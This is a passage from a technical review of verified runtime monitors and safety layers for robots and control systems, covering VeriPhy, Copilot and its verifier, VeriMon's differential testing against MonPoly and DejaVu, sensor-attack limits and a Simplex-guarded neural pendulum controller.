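The *plant monitor* checks the physical part of the model. The obstacle may move, a wheel may behave oddly, or the controller may run late, and a sensor registers these events only after they have happened. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) states the difference between these events and bad control decisions as two theorems. A bad control decision is recoverable because the layer can discard it before it takes effect. A departure from the physical model would be recoverable if the fallback had taken over when the departure began, but a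 monitor that takes samples can't guarantee that.

After each cycle, the plant monitor compares the new readings with the model. An exact comparison, d⁺ = d − vt⁺, would fail almost every time because no sensor is perfect. The safety proof needs less. A robot that passed the control monitor had at least εv of room, and after t⁺ seconds at speed v it should have at least v(ε − t⁺) left, which is enough for the rest of the cycle. The plant monitor is therefore

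0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

Suppose the robot is driving at 25 cm/s with 75 cm of room and ε = 220 ms, and somebody puts a box down in front of it. Two hundred milliseconds into the cycle, the sensor reads 20 cm. The model does not account for the jump, but the plant monitor requires only 0.5 cm, so it raises no alarm. This is correct because the next control decision will use the new distance, and 20 cm is ample. The monitor ignores departures from the model that do not undermine the safety argument. For a stationary robot the condition reduces to d⁺ ≥ 0, so an obstacle that rolls into the robot triggers an alarm only when it reaches it.

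After a control violation, the proved fallback takes over and the guarantee still holds. A plant violation means the theorem's assumptions are false, so the guarantee no longer applies. The verified loop then ends, and whatever emergency code the user has written takes over.

### The links of the proof chain

The complete safety layer is a loop, which Bohrer and colleagues call a sandbox. Each iteration calls the untrusted controller, applies the control monitor, sends either the proposed command or the fallback to the motors, reads the sensors and applies the plant monitor. A proof in KeYmaera X shows that the loop satisfies the same safety formula as the original model.

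ModelPlex and this proof rule out errors in deriving and copying the monitor's formula, such as the faulty thresholds in NASA's papers. In VeriPhy, nobody writes that formula by hand. A wrong model still produces a wrong monitor, and the chain preserves the monitor's errors in the machine code.

KeYmaera X might have a bug that lets it accept a false theorem. To rule this out, Bohrer and colleagues made it export each proof as a list of elementary steps, which a separate checker examines. They proved in Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose theorem prover, that the checker accepts only sound proofs, as long as the arithmetic facts they use are true. This built on Bohrer's earlier Isabelle proof that the logic's rules are sound, which *KeYmaera X Verification* describes along with a parallel proof that collaborators wrote in the prover Coq. The proofs for the sandboxes have about 200,000 steps,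 which Isabelle would take days to check. Compiled as a standalone program, the checker takes 6.5 seconds for the corridor robot.

At this stage, the monitor is still a formula about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), this is why a ModelPlex monitor, although mathematically correct, cannot run without error on a real machine. VeriPhy replaces each number with an interval, a pair of 32-bit integers that bound the true value from below and above. Lower bounds round down and upper bounds round up. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. In the slides that accompany the paper, Bohrer and colleagues give an example in which π is known only to lie between 3 and 4, and e between 2 and 3. The result is "false" for π < e, "true" for π < e + 3 and "unknown" for π < e + 1. The last comparison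 is in fact true, but the result is "unknown" because the intervals for π and e + 1 overlap.

A theorem in Isabelle guarantees that whenever the interval version of a formula comes out true or false, the real-number version agrees. This rules out errors from rounding and also from overflow, because the arithmetic checks every result in 64 bits and replaces any out-of-range value with infinity. Under these rules, the eight-bit monitor in the car example would have calculated an infinite stopping distance, and the car would have braked.

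The robot's units suit this arithmetic. Speeds are in millimetres per second and times in milliseconds, so their product is in micrometres. The switching distance εV is 250 × 220 = 55,000 micrometres (5.5 cm), which needs no rounding. The longest distance in the experiment, 75 cm, fits in 20 bits.

VeriPhy then generates a program in CakeML, a version of the programming language ML that has a verified compiler. A proof in the theorem prover HOL4 shows that the program carries out the sandbox loop, which rules out errors such as sending a command before testing it. The proof also covers "unknown" results. If the control monitor can't establish that a command is safe, the program uses the fallback, and if the plant monitor can't establish that the world fits the model, the program reports a violation.

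Finally, the CakeML compiler translates the program into machine code for ARM or x64 processors. Its correctness theorem rules out compiler bugs for every program. Bohrer and colleagues preferred this approach to translation validation, which they considered brittle.

The theorems about intervals and the CakeML program hold for all sandboxes, so an engineer with a new machine has to prove only the new model in KeYmaera X. The other links need no manual work. Bohrer and colleagues also generated sandboxes for a train controller and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration.

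### The experiment

The robot was a GoPiGo3, a kit built around a Raspberry Pi, with two motors, a laser distance sensor and a top speed of 25 cm/s. A control cycle took between 180 and 220 milliseconds, most of which was spent reading the distance through a Python driver. Bohrer and colleagues measured a stopping distance of about 2.5 cm from top speed. They built this margin into the distance that the program receives, so that the real robot would behave much like the model robot, which stops instantly.

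Each run began 75 cm from an obstacle. Controller A drove at a user-set speed between 10 and 25 cm/s and stopped when it should. It never violated the control monitor. Controller B drove in the same way at first, then jumped to top speed near the obstacle and kept going. The monitor overruled it, the fallback engaged at about 4.6 cm, and the robot came to rest about 2.6 cm from the obstacle.

These figures fit the theory. The robot must stop once it has less than εV = 0.22 × 25 = 5.5 cm of room. It covers 4.5 to 5.5 cm per cycle at top speed, so the first reading below the threshold can be anywhere from just under 5.5 cm down to nearly zero, and 4.6 cm is near the top of that range. The real robot travelled the last two centimetres while braking. When the experimenters moved the obstacle away, the robot followed it and stopped near its final position. When they moved it closer, the robot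 stopped before reaching it.

In simulation, Bohrer and colleagues added sensor disturbances and a malicious obstacle. Under small disturbances, the plant monitor's conditions held and the robot stayed safe. Large disturbances and the malicious obstacle triggered plant violations, as they should. The paper is inconsistent about how those runs ended. According to the text, emergency braking kept the simulated robot safe, but according to the caption to the plotted runs, the environment caused collisions. Neither outcome would contradict the theorem, which guarantees nothing after a plant violation.

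The experiment was meant to show that the layer is usable, and it did. The monitor did not stop a well-behaved controller early, 32-bit integers were precise enough, and the code was fast enough. The case for safety rests on the proofs and their assumptions, and a few runs of a slow robot add little to it.

### What remains trusted

The chain shrinks the trusted base but does not empty it. The following must still be right:

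- the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, about 12,000 lines of code, and the hand translation of definitions from one to the other
- a hand-written parser that reads exported proofs into the checker
- the arithmetic solver, because the checker takes facts about real numbers on trust
- the separation of the monitor's memory from the untrusted controller
- the drivers for the sensor, the clock and the motors
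- the bounds on sensor error and cycle time.

Errors in the prover cores and the parser seem the least worrying. A false safety proof would get through only if KeYmaera X and Isabelle both wrongly accepted it, and the checker prints the theorem it has accepted so a person can compare it with the intended one. The arithmetic solver is a larger gap. Solvers that produce checkable proofs exist, but Bohrer and colleagues did not use them because none were fast enough for problems of this size. They leave the memory assumption, condition 6, to the separate field of verified isolation.

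The assumption about cycle time is weaker than it looks because the ε of 220 ms is the longest cycle observed, not a proven worst case. The plant monitor checks t⁺ ≤ ε, but only after the late cycle has ended, and at top speed the robot travels 2.5 cm in every extra 100 ms.

A cycle that never ends is worse, and it can happen because the loop calls the untrusted controller as an ordinary function and waits for it to return. The formal specification assumes that every such external function returns a result, so the theorem does not cover a controller that hangs. If one did, neither monitor would run again, and the motors would presumably continue with the last command they received. VeriPhy's loop lacks the timer that Sha's sorting example had for this case.

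The monitor can also stop because it runs out of memory. CakeML programs manage memory automatically, and the compiled program may exit with an out-of-memory error. The end-to-end theorem explicitly does not cover this outcome. The program clears unused memory once per cycle, when there is little to clear, so that memory management is less likely to delay a cycle. A later paper, *Do you have space for dessert?* (2020), presents a method of proving how much memory a given CakeML program needs to never run out, and Gomez-Londoño and Myreen propose a new version of it in *A flat reachability-based measure for CakeML’s cost semantics*. Ruling out the exit in VeriPhy would still require such a proof for the sandbox program.

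### A realistic vehicle and a looser fit

A robot that never moves satisfies the corridor theorem, and the corridor model leaves out steering and acceleration. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) addresses both limits. Its vehicle accelerates, brakes and steers along arcs and straight lines from one waypoint to the next. Safety means staying within a set tolerance of the planned path and meeting the speed limit at each waypoint. Whether this also prevents collisions depends on the plan. A second theorem, on progress, shows that as long as the vehicle is moving forward and has not passed its waypoint, some permitted sequence of accelerations will get it there within the speed limit.

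The proofs took much more work than those for the corridor robot. The safety proof required 279 manual interactions with KeYmaera X and the progress proof 589, and the prover completed about 280,000 further steps. VeriPhy then produced the monitor automatically.

Bohrer and colleagues tested it in AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics they had not written. They compared a crude controller that steers hard left or hard right, three gentler ones that steer in proportion to the error, and amateur human drivers. The tolerance was one metre. The control monitor flagged violations in only 0.1 to 4.7 per cent of checks. The plant monitor flagged them far more often, as the table shows.

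| Course | Hard left or right | Slowest proportional | Fastest proportional | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns, medium speed | 36.8% | 8.2% | 14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns, low speed | 18.6% | 4.0% | 11% | 21.1% |
| Wide curves, high speed | did not finish | 66% | 66% | 48% |

No run violated safety. But on the fast course, the proportional controllers broke the model's assumptions in two thirds of the checks, and the theorem did not apply in those cases. The safety record on that course is therefore mostly evidence from simulation, and the proof supports only the remaining third. On the other two courses, the proof covers nearly all of the driving when the controller is well tuned. The monitor's alarms are also useful for measuring how often the model fits, and Bohrer and colleagues suggest using them to improve the model.

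Later work by the group rebuilt the method on hybrid games, in which a controller plays against its environment. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the aim was to make verified execution more robust and support a wider range of models.

### Trust in the monitor's measurements

This reasoning applies only to the numbers that reach the monitor. VeriPhy's program treats each reading as exact, although the robot's sensor can be off by 3 cm in either direction. Bohrer and colleagues allowed a margin of about 3 cm for sensor and motor errors, but this margin is outside the proof. Without it, a robot 2.5 cm from a wall could measure 5.5 cm, pass the control monitor and drive 5.5 cm. The plant monitor wouldn't catch the error, because both monitors set only a lower limit on the measured distance. The sensor also has a detection rate of about 94 per cent, so it sometimes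 misses an obstacle.

Mitsch and Platzer account for bounded sensor error in the proof. If a reading may be wrong by up to Δ, the controller must choose a command that is safe for every true value within Δ of the reading. The corridor robot may therefore drive only if its sensor reads at least 5.5 + 3 = 8.5 cm. Their theorem requires somewhat more, because the robot must still have a safe choice if the next reading errs in the opposite direction.

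Their monitor then takes two successive readings and checks whether the model allows at least one pair of true values, each within Δ of its reading. It would reject a distance that suddenly grew by more than 6 cm, so it would catch some of the long readings that VeriPhy's plant monitor accepts. It would also raise an alarm when an obstacle actually moved away.

Comparing readings only in pairs can miss a slow drift, because each comparison ignores earlier readings. Over n steps the undetected drift can reach 2Δ(n + 1), which for the robot's sensor is 66 cm after ten cycles, or about two seconds. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of an aircraft that measures another's constant speed of 0.5 with an error of up to 0.1. When the measured speed begins to drift, the pairwise monitor accepts two bad readings and flags the drift only when a single step is too large. They address this with a rolling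 estimate, in which the monitor keeps a range of true values compatible with all readings so far and narrows it with each new one, so it detects the drift earlier.

These results assume that a working sensor's error stays within Δ. They don't cover a broken sensor or one that somebody has corrupted, whose error can be arbitrarily large. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) asks when a monitor can still evaluate its switching condition with such sensors. The setting is a mobile phone network where a learned controller balances load between cells, and many of the monitor's measurements come from handsets the operator doesn't control.

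The answer is an exact condition. Suppose up to q measurement channels may report anything at all, and the other readings are free of noise. A monitor that leaves the learned controller alone until the system has left a set trigger region can guarantee safety if and only if the system is *2q-sparse observable* for the safety-relevant output. This means that after the removal of any 2q channels, the remaining ones still determine, over time, the quantities that decide whether the system is safe. (The "only if" part assumes that the learned controller is able to steer the system into the states that the remaining channels cannot distinguish.)

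The number is 2q because the monitor cannot identify which channels are false. Two different states can each match the readings on all but q channels, and those q channels may differ between the two states. Only the channels outside both groups can distinguish the states. In the simplest case, where several sensors measure a single quantity, tolerating one false sensor takes three sensors. The corridor robot has only one distance sensor, so it cannot tolerate a false one.

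Al-Eryani's condition concerns only the information the monitor needs. In a simulated ring of six cells, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel if safety depended on the load in every cell, but three if safety depended only on the total load. Trusted channels help even more. With three counters computed inside the network's own base stations, the trusted readings alone determined the state, so all six handset channels could be false at once. With two counters, the limit was still one.

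Real readings contain noise, and then the exact condition becomes a trade-off between safety and availability. If the noise has a known limit, a monitor can stay safe by switching to the fallback whenever any state compatible with the readings lies outside the trigger region. Unless enough channels are sound, it will do so constantly and the learned controller will never run. Al-Eryani proves that the controller can run undisturbed inside a smaller region of radius τ₀ if and only if

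γ ≥ 2n/(τ − τ₀)

where γ measures how clearly the readings reveal the safety-relevant output after the removal of any 2q channels, n is the limit on the noise, and τ is the radius of the trigger region. In the paper's reference network γ is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20, so the layer can tolerate noise up to about 0.046.

The results apply to a linear approximation of the network, a monitor that reacts without delay, and a fixed set of corrupted channels. The condition is also easy to misjudge from data. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from the reference network, a model error of about 0.14 per cent raised the calculated number of tolerable corrupted channels from one to three, while γ hardly changed. An operator who relied on that number alone would have overestimated by two how many corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate.

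## Bugs in monitor software: Copilot and VeriMon

VeriPhy's monitors have a proof that extends to machine code, which few other monitoring tools offer. Engineers usually write a monitor as a short specification and rely on a tool to run it. The tool may be a compiler that turns each specification into its own program, or a general program that reads any specification and evaluates it as events arrive. A bug in either kind of tool can break condition 3 for many monitors.

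Researchers have found bugs in NASA's Copilot, which compiles monitors, and in MonPoly, a general program that checks streams of events against formulas in temporal logic. To catch errors introduced by Copilot, a second tool checks each program after compilation. For MonPoly, researchers proved a version of the algorithm correct and then compared other monitors with it.

### A thermostat in Copilot

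Copilot is a language for writing monitors. It is built inside the programming language Haskell and compiles to C. NASA uses it on experimental drones and rovers. Scott, Dodds and colleagues (2023) explain it with a thermostat example in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)*.

A Copilot program describes *streams*, which are sequences with one value per time step. The thermostat's input stream comes from a temperature probe that delivers a whole number from 0 to 255. Another stream converts this number to degrees Celsius, so that 0 means −50 °C and 255 means 100 °C. A third stream averages five successive temperatures to smooth out noise. Two *triggers* check this average. One calls a function named "heaton" when the average is below 18 °C, and the other calls "heatoff" when it is above 21 °C. Copilot doesn't supply these functions, called handlers, so whoever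 builds the thermostat has to write them. In a safety layer, the handler would be the code that gives control to the fallback.

Streams go on forever, but the monitor has to run in a fixed amount of memory. The compiler therefore rejects any specification that needs an unlimited history. It keeps the history each stream needs in a *ring buffer*, a fixed-length array in which each new value overwrites the oldest one. The thermostat's buffer has five entries, which all start at 19.5, and an index that marks the oldest entry. The surrounding software calls the function "step" once per time step. This function computes the average, calls a handler if a limit is crossed, overwrites the oldest temperature with the new one and advances the index by one.

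Suppose the probe delivers 150 and then 95, which convert to 38.2 °C and 5.9 °C.

| Call | Buffer at the start | Average | Handler called | Value then stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 19.5 | none | 38.2 |
| 2 | 38.2, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 23.2 | heatoff | 5.9 |
| 3 | 38.2, 5.9, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 20.5 | none | the next reading |

The generated code contains no loops or recursion, so each step finishes as long as the handlers do, and the monitor can't run out of memory during a flight, unlike VeriPhy's program, which in principle can.

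### Checking each program after compilation

A reader can compare the thermostat's specification with its C code by eye, but real flight monitors are much longer. Proving the whole compiler correct would cover every monitor. Such proofs have tended to take several people several years, and the company Galois and its NASA partners had a smaller budget. They chose translation validation, which checks one compiled program at a time. Their tool, CopilotVerifier, took just under a year to build.

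The verifier works on formulas that describe a single time step. To get them from the C code, it first uses Clang, a C compiler, to translate the code into LLVM bitcode, an intermediate form between C and machine code. Crucible, a symbolic simulator, then executes the bitcode with symbols in place of numbers and records what happens to the memory. CopilotTheorem, a Copilot library, produces the corresponding formulas from the specification. Both sets of formulas go to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or establishes that there are none. The solver searches for values on which the two sets disagree.

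The proof depends on a correspondence between the stream and the buffer. Let s(n) be the thermostat's temperature stream at position n, b the buffer and j the index. After n steps, the correspondence is

s(n + i) = b[(j + i) mod 5] for i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

In words, reading the buffer once round from its oldest entry gives the five stream values that the specification uses at this point. The verifier proves three things about this correspondence:

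1. It holds at the start, because all five entries and all five initial stream values are 19.5.
2. Every step preserves it. Suppose the buffer holds p, q, r, s and t, from oldest to newest, and the new temperature is u. The specification moves on to q, r, s, t, u. The C code writes u over p and moves the index to q, so reading round from there also gives q, r, s, t, u.
3. In every step, the C code calls a handler exactly when the specification's trigger is true, and passes it the same value.

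Because the letters can stand for any temperatures, the second proof covers every step of every run. Two systems related in this way are called *bisimilar*. The final inference, from these three facts to agreement at all times, is an induction that SMT solvers cannot express, so the verifier relies on a general mathematical argument for it.

An expanded version of the work, *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025), lists the proof goals for the thermostat, with five for the initial state and 44 for the step. Of the 44, ten require values to be equal and 30 require array accesses to stay in bounds. The other four concern the triggers, because each of the two handlers needs one goal for when the code calls it and one for the value it receives.

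Other programs also need goals about arithmetic. The C standard does not define what happens when a signed integer overflows, so a compiler may assume that it never does. For a signed 32-bit number x, the sum x + 42 is safe only if x is less than 2³¹ − 42 = 2,147,483,606. (The extended report prints a limit ten higher, presumably an error in the text and not in the tool.) By default, verification fails if such an operation could overflow. A second mode allows both the specification and the C code to fail, provided they fail on the same inputs. The tool's documentation, Galois' *copilot-verifier* (2025), describes a weakness in this mode. Clang sometimes widens 16-bit numbers to 32 bits before adding them, so an overflow in the C code can disappear before verification.

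### Eight bugs in the compiler

The developers tried the verifier on examples from Copilot's own test suite. Scott and colleagues cite eight bug reports that resulted, all since fixed.

| Kind of bug | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 2 | The C code reads outside a stream's buffer |
| Wrong C code | 4 | Streams of arrays or structures produce invalid code |
| Mismatched meaning | 2 | The sign of zero is 0 in the specification and 1 in the C code |

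At least two of the four bugs in the middle row make a C compiler reject the program, so that monitor could not be used in flight. The sign error is more dangerous because the program compiles and runs. Copilot's signum function should return 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative ones and 0 for zero. A monitor that used the faulty version to test whether a vehicle had stopped would have treated a stationary vehicle as moving forward.

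Reading outside a buffer is hard to notice because the program just reads whatever lies next to it in memory. Copilot's developers also use randomised testing. Scott and colleagues accept that this could have caught some of these bugs, but think it would probably have missed some of the memory errors, at least one of which went unnoticed for a long time. They don't estimate how many deployed monitors the bugs affected.

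A team at NASA's Langley Research Center has since flown verified monitors on drones. The monitors raised an alert before potentially dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof was only part of the evidence that they were safe to fly. For condition 5, the evidence that they used limited time and memory and would not crash still came from randomised tests and memory measurements.

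### What CopilotVerifier takes on trust

Copilot is under active development, and Stackage's *copilot-libraries* page lists version 4.8 as the latest release in September 2026. The verifier became part of the main Copilot repository in July 2025, according to Hackage's *Changelog for copilot-verifier-4.6* (2025). Earlier that year, it gained a choice of solvers and stricter floating-point handling. The verifier now handles every example in Copilot's test suite. Its main limits are the tools it depends on, compiler optimisation, floating-point arithmetic and the handlers.

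An error in Clang, Crucible, CopilotTheorem or the solver could let a wrong monitor pass. The evidence is strongest for Crucible's model of bitcode, because a related tool has run on many problems from a verification competition. The developers have no comparable test for CopilotTheorem's account of what a specification means, and rely on careful engineering and on comparing that account by hand with Copilot's interpreter.

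Such tools do contain errors. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how *fuzzing*, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to expose bugs, revealed soundness bugs in major commercial equivalence checkers. Hardware companies trust these checkers enough to approve chip designs, and a soundness bug can make a checker accept two different designs as equivalent. The essay leaves open how dangerous bugs in verification tools are. In Copilot's case, a harmful error would need two faults, one in the compiler and one in the verifier that happens to hide it. That is less likely than either fault alone, although a shared misunderstanding of the Copilot language could produce both.

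The verifier always runs Clang at its lowest optimisation setting. At higher settings, Clang turns an array with one entry into a plain variable, and the verifier can no longer find the buffer. Engineers may still use optimised code or code from a different compiler on the aircraft, but the proof then covers a different translation from the one they use. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, would remove the need to trust Clang here. Copilot's developers have experimented with it, but at the time it didn't support many of the processors their users needed. It now supports more, and they plan to try again.

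SMT solvers have difficulty with floating-point numbers. By default, the verifier treats each floating-point operation as an unknown function and checks only that the specification and the C code apply the same operations to the same values in the same order. This is sound, but a correct program can fail the check. The thermostat multiplies each reading by 150/255. If Haskell does the division before building the stream, both sides contain 0.5882353 and the proof succeeds. If the specification leaves the division in the stream, the C compiler calculates the result in advance, so the two sides no longer match and the proof fails. VeriPhy's developers had objected to translation validation because of this kind of brittleness. The newer, stricter mode interprets basic floating-point arithmetic properly, but it stops when it reaches a function such as sine.

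The default treatment also limits what a successful proof establishes. Scott and colleagues verified a monitor that warns when a drone comes too close to another aircraft. The monitor uses their relative positions and speeds to calculate how near they will pass and how soon. The proof's one substantial goal was to show that the C code issues a warning exactly when the specification does. The solver proved this in under a second because it never had to calculate a distance. The proof guarantees that the C code follows the formula as written, but it doesn't bound the rounding error in the answer.

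The proof does not cover the handlers, which CopilotVerifier replaces with stand-ins that record when the code calls them and with which values. It assumes that the real handlers are free of memory errors and never write to the monitor's memory. A handler that changed one buffer entry would break the correspondence from then on. In a safety layer, the handler switches to the fallback, so CopilotVerifier can establish that the monitor calls the handler correctly but not that the switch takes place.

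Engineers can also add assumptions. If the verifier can't show that an addition won't overflow, they may declare that a sensor never delivers the largest possible number. The verifier accepts this without proof, so the declaration becomes part of the trusted base.

According to a release announcement on the Haskell mailing list, NASA's tool Ogma can now use Copilot to produce the logic of flight and robotics applications as well as their monitors. This raises a question about condition 7, because a bug like the one in signum could put the same error into a vehicle's controller and its monitor if both went through the same compiler.

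### VeriMon: proving the algorithm

MonPoly evaluates every formula with a single algorithm rather than producing a separate program for each specification. Checking its outputs one at a time would therefore never show that it will evaluate the next formula correctly.

Its language is *metric first-order temporal logic*, which can refer to data and to time limits as well as to the order of events. An example is the rule

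access(x) → (¬release(x) S[0, 1 s] acquire(x)).

The S stands for "since". The rule is that a program may access a resource x only if it acquired x within the last second and has not released it since. MonPoly reports every position in the event stream where a formula is true, along with the values that make it true, so a user finds violations by giving it the negation of the rule.

In 2019, Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, wrote a simplified form of MonPoly's algorithm in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL and proved it correct for every formula it accepts. The resulting monitor is called VeriMon. Its guarantee has two parts:

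- *Soundness*: every match that VeriMon reports is a true match under the logic's definition.
- *Eventual completeness*: if the events so far make a match certain, whatever happens later, VeriMon reports it after finitely many further events.

VeriMon accepts only formulas whose matches it can list. It rejects the formula "A(x) did not happen", for example, because infinitely many values of x satisfy it. It also requires time windows that extend into the future to have an end.

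The word "eventual" matters for a safety layer because it sets no limit on the delay. Suppose every request must get an answer one or two seconds later. Clients d and e send requests at second 1, d gets an answer at second 2, and the next event comes at second 5. The request from e is a violation as soon as second 3 has passed, but VeriMon reports it only at second 5 because it needs a new event to determine that the window has closed. Without another event, it would never report the violation. The theorem covers which answers VeriMon gives, so condition 5 needs a separate argument. Formulas that refer only to the present and the past avoid this particular delay.

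Isabelle generated about 2,800 lines of OCaml code from the definition of VeriMon's algorithm. To make this usable, Schneider and colleagues added about 130 lines of unverified code and reused the parts of MonPoly that read formulas and event logs. The trusted base therefore includes the added and reused code, Isabelle's proof kernel and code generator, and the OCaml compiler and runtime system. VeriPhy had avoided relying on the OCaml compiler and runtime system by using the verified CakeML compiler. VeriMon's proof took only about 3,000 lines of Isabelle, but the monitor was slower than MonPoly, processing about 4,000 events a second on a formula for which MonPoly processed 23,000.

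### Testing other monitors against VeriMon

A slow monitor that is known to be correct can serve as a reference for testing faster ones. *Differential testing* means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. A disagreement normally shows only that at least one of them is wrong, but if one has been proved correct, the error is probably in the other.

Schneider and colleagues generated 1,000 random formulas for each combination of size (two to five operators) and number of variables (up to six), and tested each formula on four random event streams. They compared VeriMon with MonPoly and with DejaVu, an independent monitor for formulas about the past. They found two kinds of discrepancy in MonPoly and three in DejaVu.

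The most serious MonPoly error appears with a formula of one line and a stream of one event. Let Q(x, y) mean that x sent a command to y. The formula

Q(x, y) ∧ ¬(P(x) S Q(y, x))

should match whenever x sends a command to y, unless y has sent one to x and P(x) has been true ever since. Schneider and colleagues give the smallest failing case in their slides, where the only event is Q(1, 2). The correct answer is x = 1 and y = 2, because 2 never sent 1 anything. MonPoly got this wrong. The error occurs only when the variables appear in a different order in the two halves of the formula, as in Q(x, y) and Q(y, x). Presumably MonPoly confused the two, took the command from 1 to 2 as one from 2 to 1, and reported no match. If the formula described a violation, the violation would go unreported. The fault was in a heavily optimised part of the code.

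DejaVu's discrepancies are less clearly bugs. One is that it can't read a formula that consists only of arithmetic. The others arise because "there exists an x" covers only values that have already appeared in the event stream. DejaVu's developers had documented this, but it can still surprise a user. Let P(24) mean that component 24 reports itself healthy, and let the rule be that no x exists with x = 24 and without P(x). If component 24 has never sent a message, DejaVu should report a violation at every step, but it reports none because the number 24 has never appeared in the event stream.

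The following year, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues extended VeriMon to VeriMon+ in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*. They added sums, averages, regular expressions and faster algorithms, all verified in about 15,000 lines of Isabelle. Tests against VeriMon+ uncovered five further classes of discrepancy in MonPoly and one in Hydra, another monitor from the same research group. The table combines the results of both rounds of testing.

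| Monitor | Discrepancy | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| MonPoly | Wrong matches for some "since" formulas | 1 |
| MonPoly | Extra match reported after the last event | 1 |
| MonPoly | Late reports for some formulas about the future | 2 |
| MonPoly | Inconsistent sums and other summaries; a crash on the median of some text values | 1 |
| MonPoly | Wrong update of a maximum or minimum when old values expire | 1 |
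| MonPoly | Empty time windows accepted and evaluated wrongly | 1 |
| DejaVu | Formula not accepted | 1 |
| DejaVu | Violations missed because of the restricted "there exists" | 2 |
| Hydra | Late report at the end of a log | 1 |

A bug in MonPoly could delay some reports indefinitely. For a certain kind of formula, it reported matches only after a gap of more than one time unit between two events. On a stream with an event in every time unit, it would have reported no matches until the stream paused. Basin and colleagues proposed corrections for the problems they found in MonPoly, and its development version now includes them.

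At least two of the wrong results, the "since" error and the one with the maximum and minimum, came from code written to make MonPoly faster. Users want that speed, so a correct but slow reference solves only part of the problem. VeriMon+ shows that a proof can cover optimised algorithms too. On a formula that combines several large tables of events, with 1,000 events per time unit, VeriMon+ took 2.5 seconds and MonPoly took 38. But on a query for the most frequent value, with 200 events per time unit, MonPoly took 0.9 seconds and VeriMon+ had not finished after a minute.

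VeriMon now runs inside MonPoly as an option. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) compared VeriMon, MonPoly, DejaVu and a simple monitor written for the study, using recorded actions of language models that operate software tools. All four evaluated the same rule on the same record, and each reported 347 violations. DejaVu's agreement is useful because DejaVu works by a different method and has its own parser. If MonPoly's parser misread a formula, MonPoly and VeriMon could both give the same wrong answer, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

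### Choosing between the two remedies

Translation validation suits a compiler that keeps changing, because after each new release engineers rerun the verifier on their own monitors instead of repairing a large proof. However, they have to trust more tools, and they cannot tell whether a specification will pass until they try it. A proof of the algorithm covers every acceptable formula in advance, but specialists have to do new proof work whenever the algorithm changes.

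A Copilot monitor runs in fixed memory, which suits a flight computer. VeriMon is better suited to log analysis than to a control loop with tight deadlines, because its tables can grow with the number of events and its OCaml code manages memory automatically. CopilotVerifier's proof ends at unoptimised bitcode and VeriMon's ends before the OCaml compiler, so neither covers the machine code that runs.

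### When the specification itself is wrong

Both remedies take the specification as the standard of correctness. Scott and colleagues distinguish *verification*, which checks whether the compiled code meets the specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification enforces what its writer intended. Verification falls under condition 3 and validation under condition 1.

The thermostat's C code matches its specification but still reacts one call late. The specification puts five initial values in front of the temperature readings and averages five values at a time, so the newest reading never enters the current average, as the earlier table shows. The probe delivers 38.2 °C during the first call, but the monitor calls "heatoff" only during the second. The specification contains this delay, so CopilotVerifier confirms that the C code has it too.

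A one-step delay makes no difference to a heated room, but it matters for the car from the first section, which approaches a wall at 20 m/s. If a monitor with the same flaw ran every 0.2 seconds, it would brake the car 4 m too late. With the switching distance of 44 m, the car would hit the wall at about 6.3 m/s, even though every proof goal would still pass.

The aircraft-distance monitor has a similar gap. Floating-point arithmetic has a value called "not a number", which results from invalid calculations such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether this value is below a limit comes out false. If a faulty sensor delivered it as the horizontal position of the other aircraft, the tests for a horizontal conflict would all come out false and the monitor would issue no warning. The C code would still match the specification, so a designer who wanted a warning when the position is unknown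 would have to add that rule.

Copilot has some support for validation, since engineers can use a theorem prover to check whether a specification has a certain property. For the thermostat, they might check whether a reading of 100 °C changes the average in the same step. The prover would show that it doesn't, but an engineer has to think of the property first.

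## Meeting deadlines: a neural pendulum controller on a shared chip

A monitor that computes the right answer can still fail by delivering it too late. The evidence on timing has been limited so far. VeriPhy's proof used the longest observed control cycle, and the team that flew Copilot monitors relied on randomised tests. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a safety layer that shares a chip with the neural network it guards, and published timings for each step.

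The controller balances a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely at the arm's end. The controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the arm. The pendulum's state consists of the angles of the arm and pole and the speeds at which those angles change. An upright pole starts to fall as soon as the controller responds late, so the pendulum is a common test for real-time control.

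### Two systems on one chip

The chip is an AMD Zynq UltraScale+ with four main processor cores. CLARE, a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware, divides it into two virtual machines. One runs Linux and the neural network on three virtual processors. The other runs the monitor and the fallback on one virtual processor under Erika3, a small real-time operating system. Separate computers would isolate the two systems better, but many robots can't accommodate the extra size, weight and power use.

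Only the Erika3 side can reach the sensors and the motor. It measures the state and sends it to Linux through a one-way port, and the network's command comes back through another. The network therefore has no other route to the motor, as long as CLARE keeps the two sides apart. (Formally verified isolation exists, in the seL4 kernel for example, but Nesti and colleagues offer no such proof for CLARE.)

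Four tasks run under Erika3, and each has to finish before its next period begins. As in the 1995 Simplex design, tasks that run more often have higher priority.

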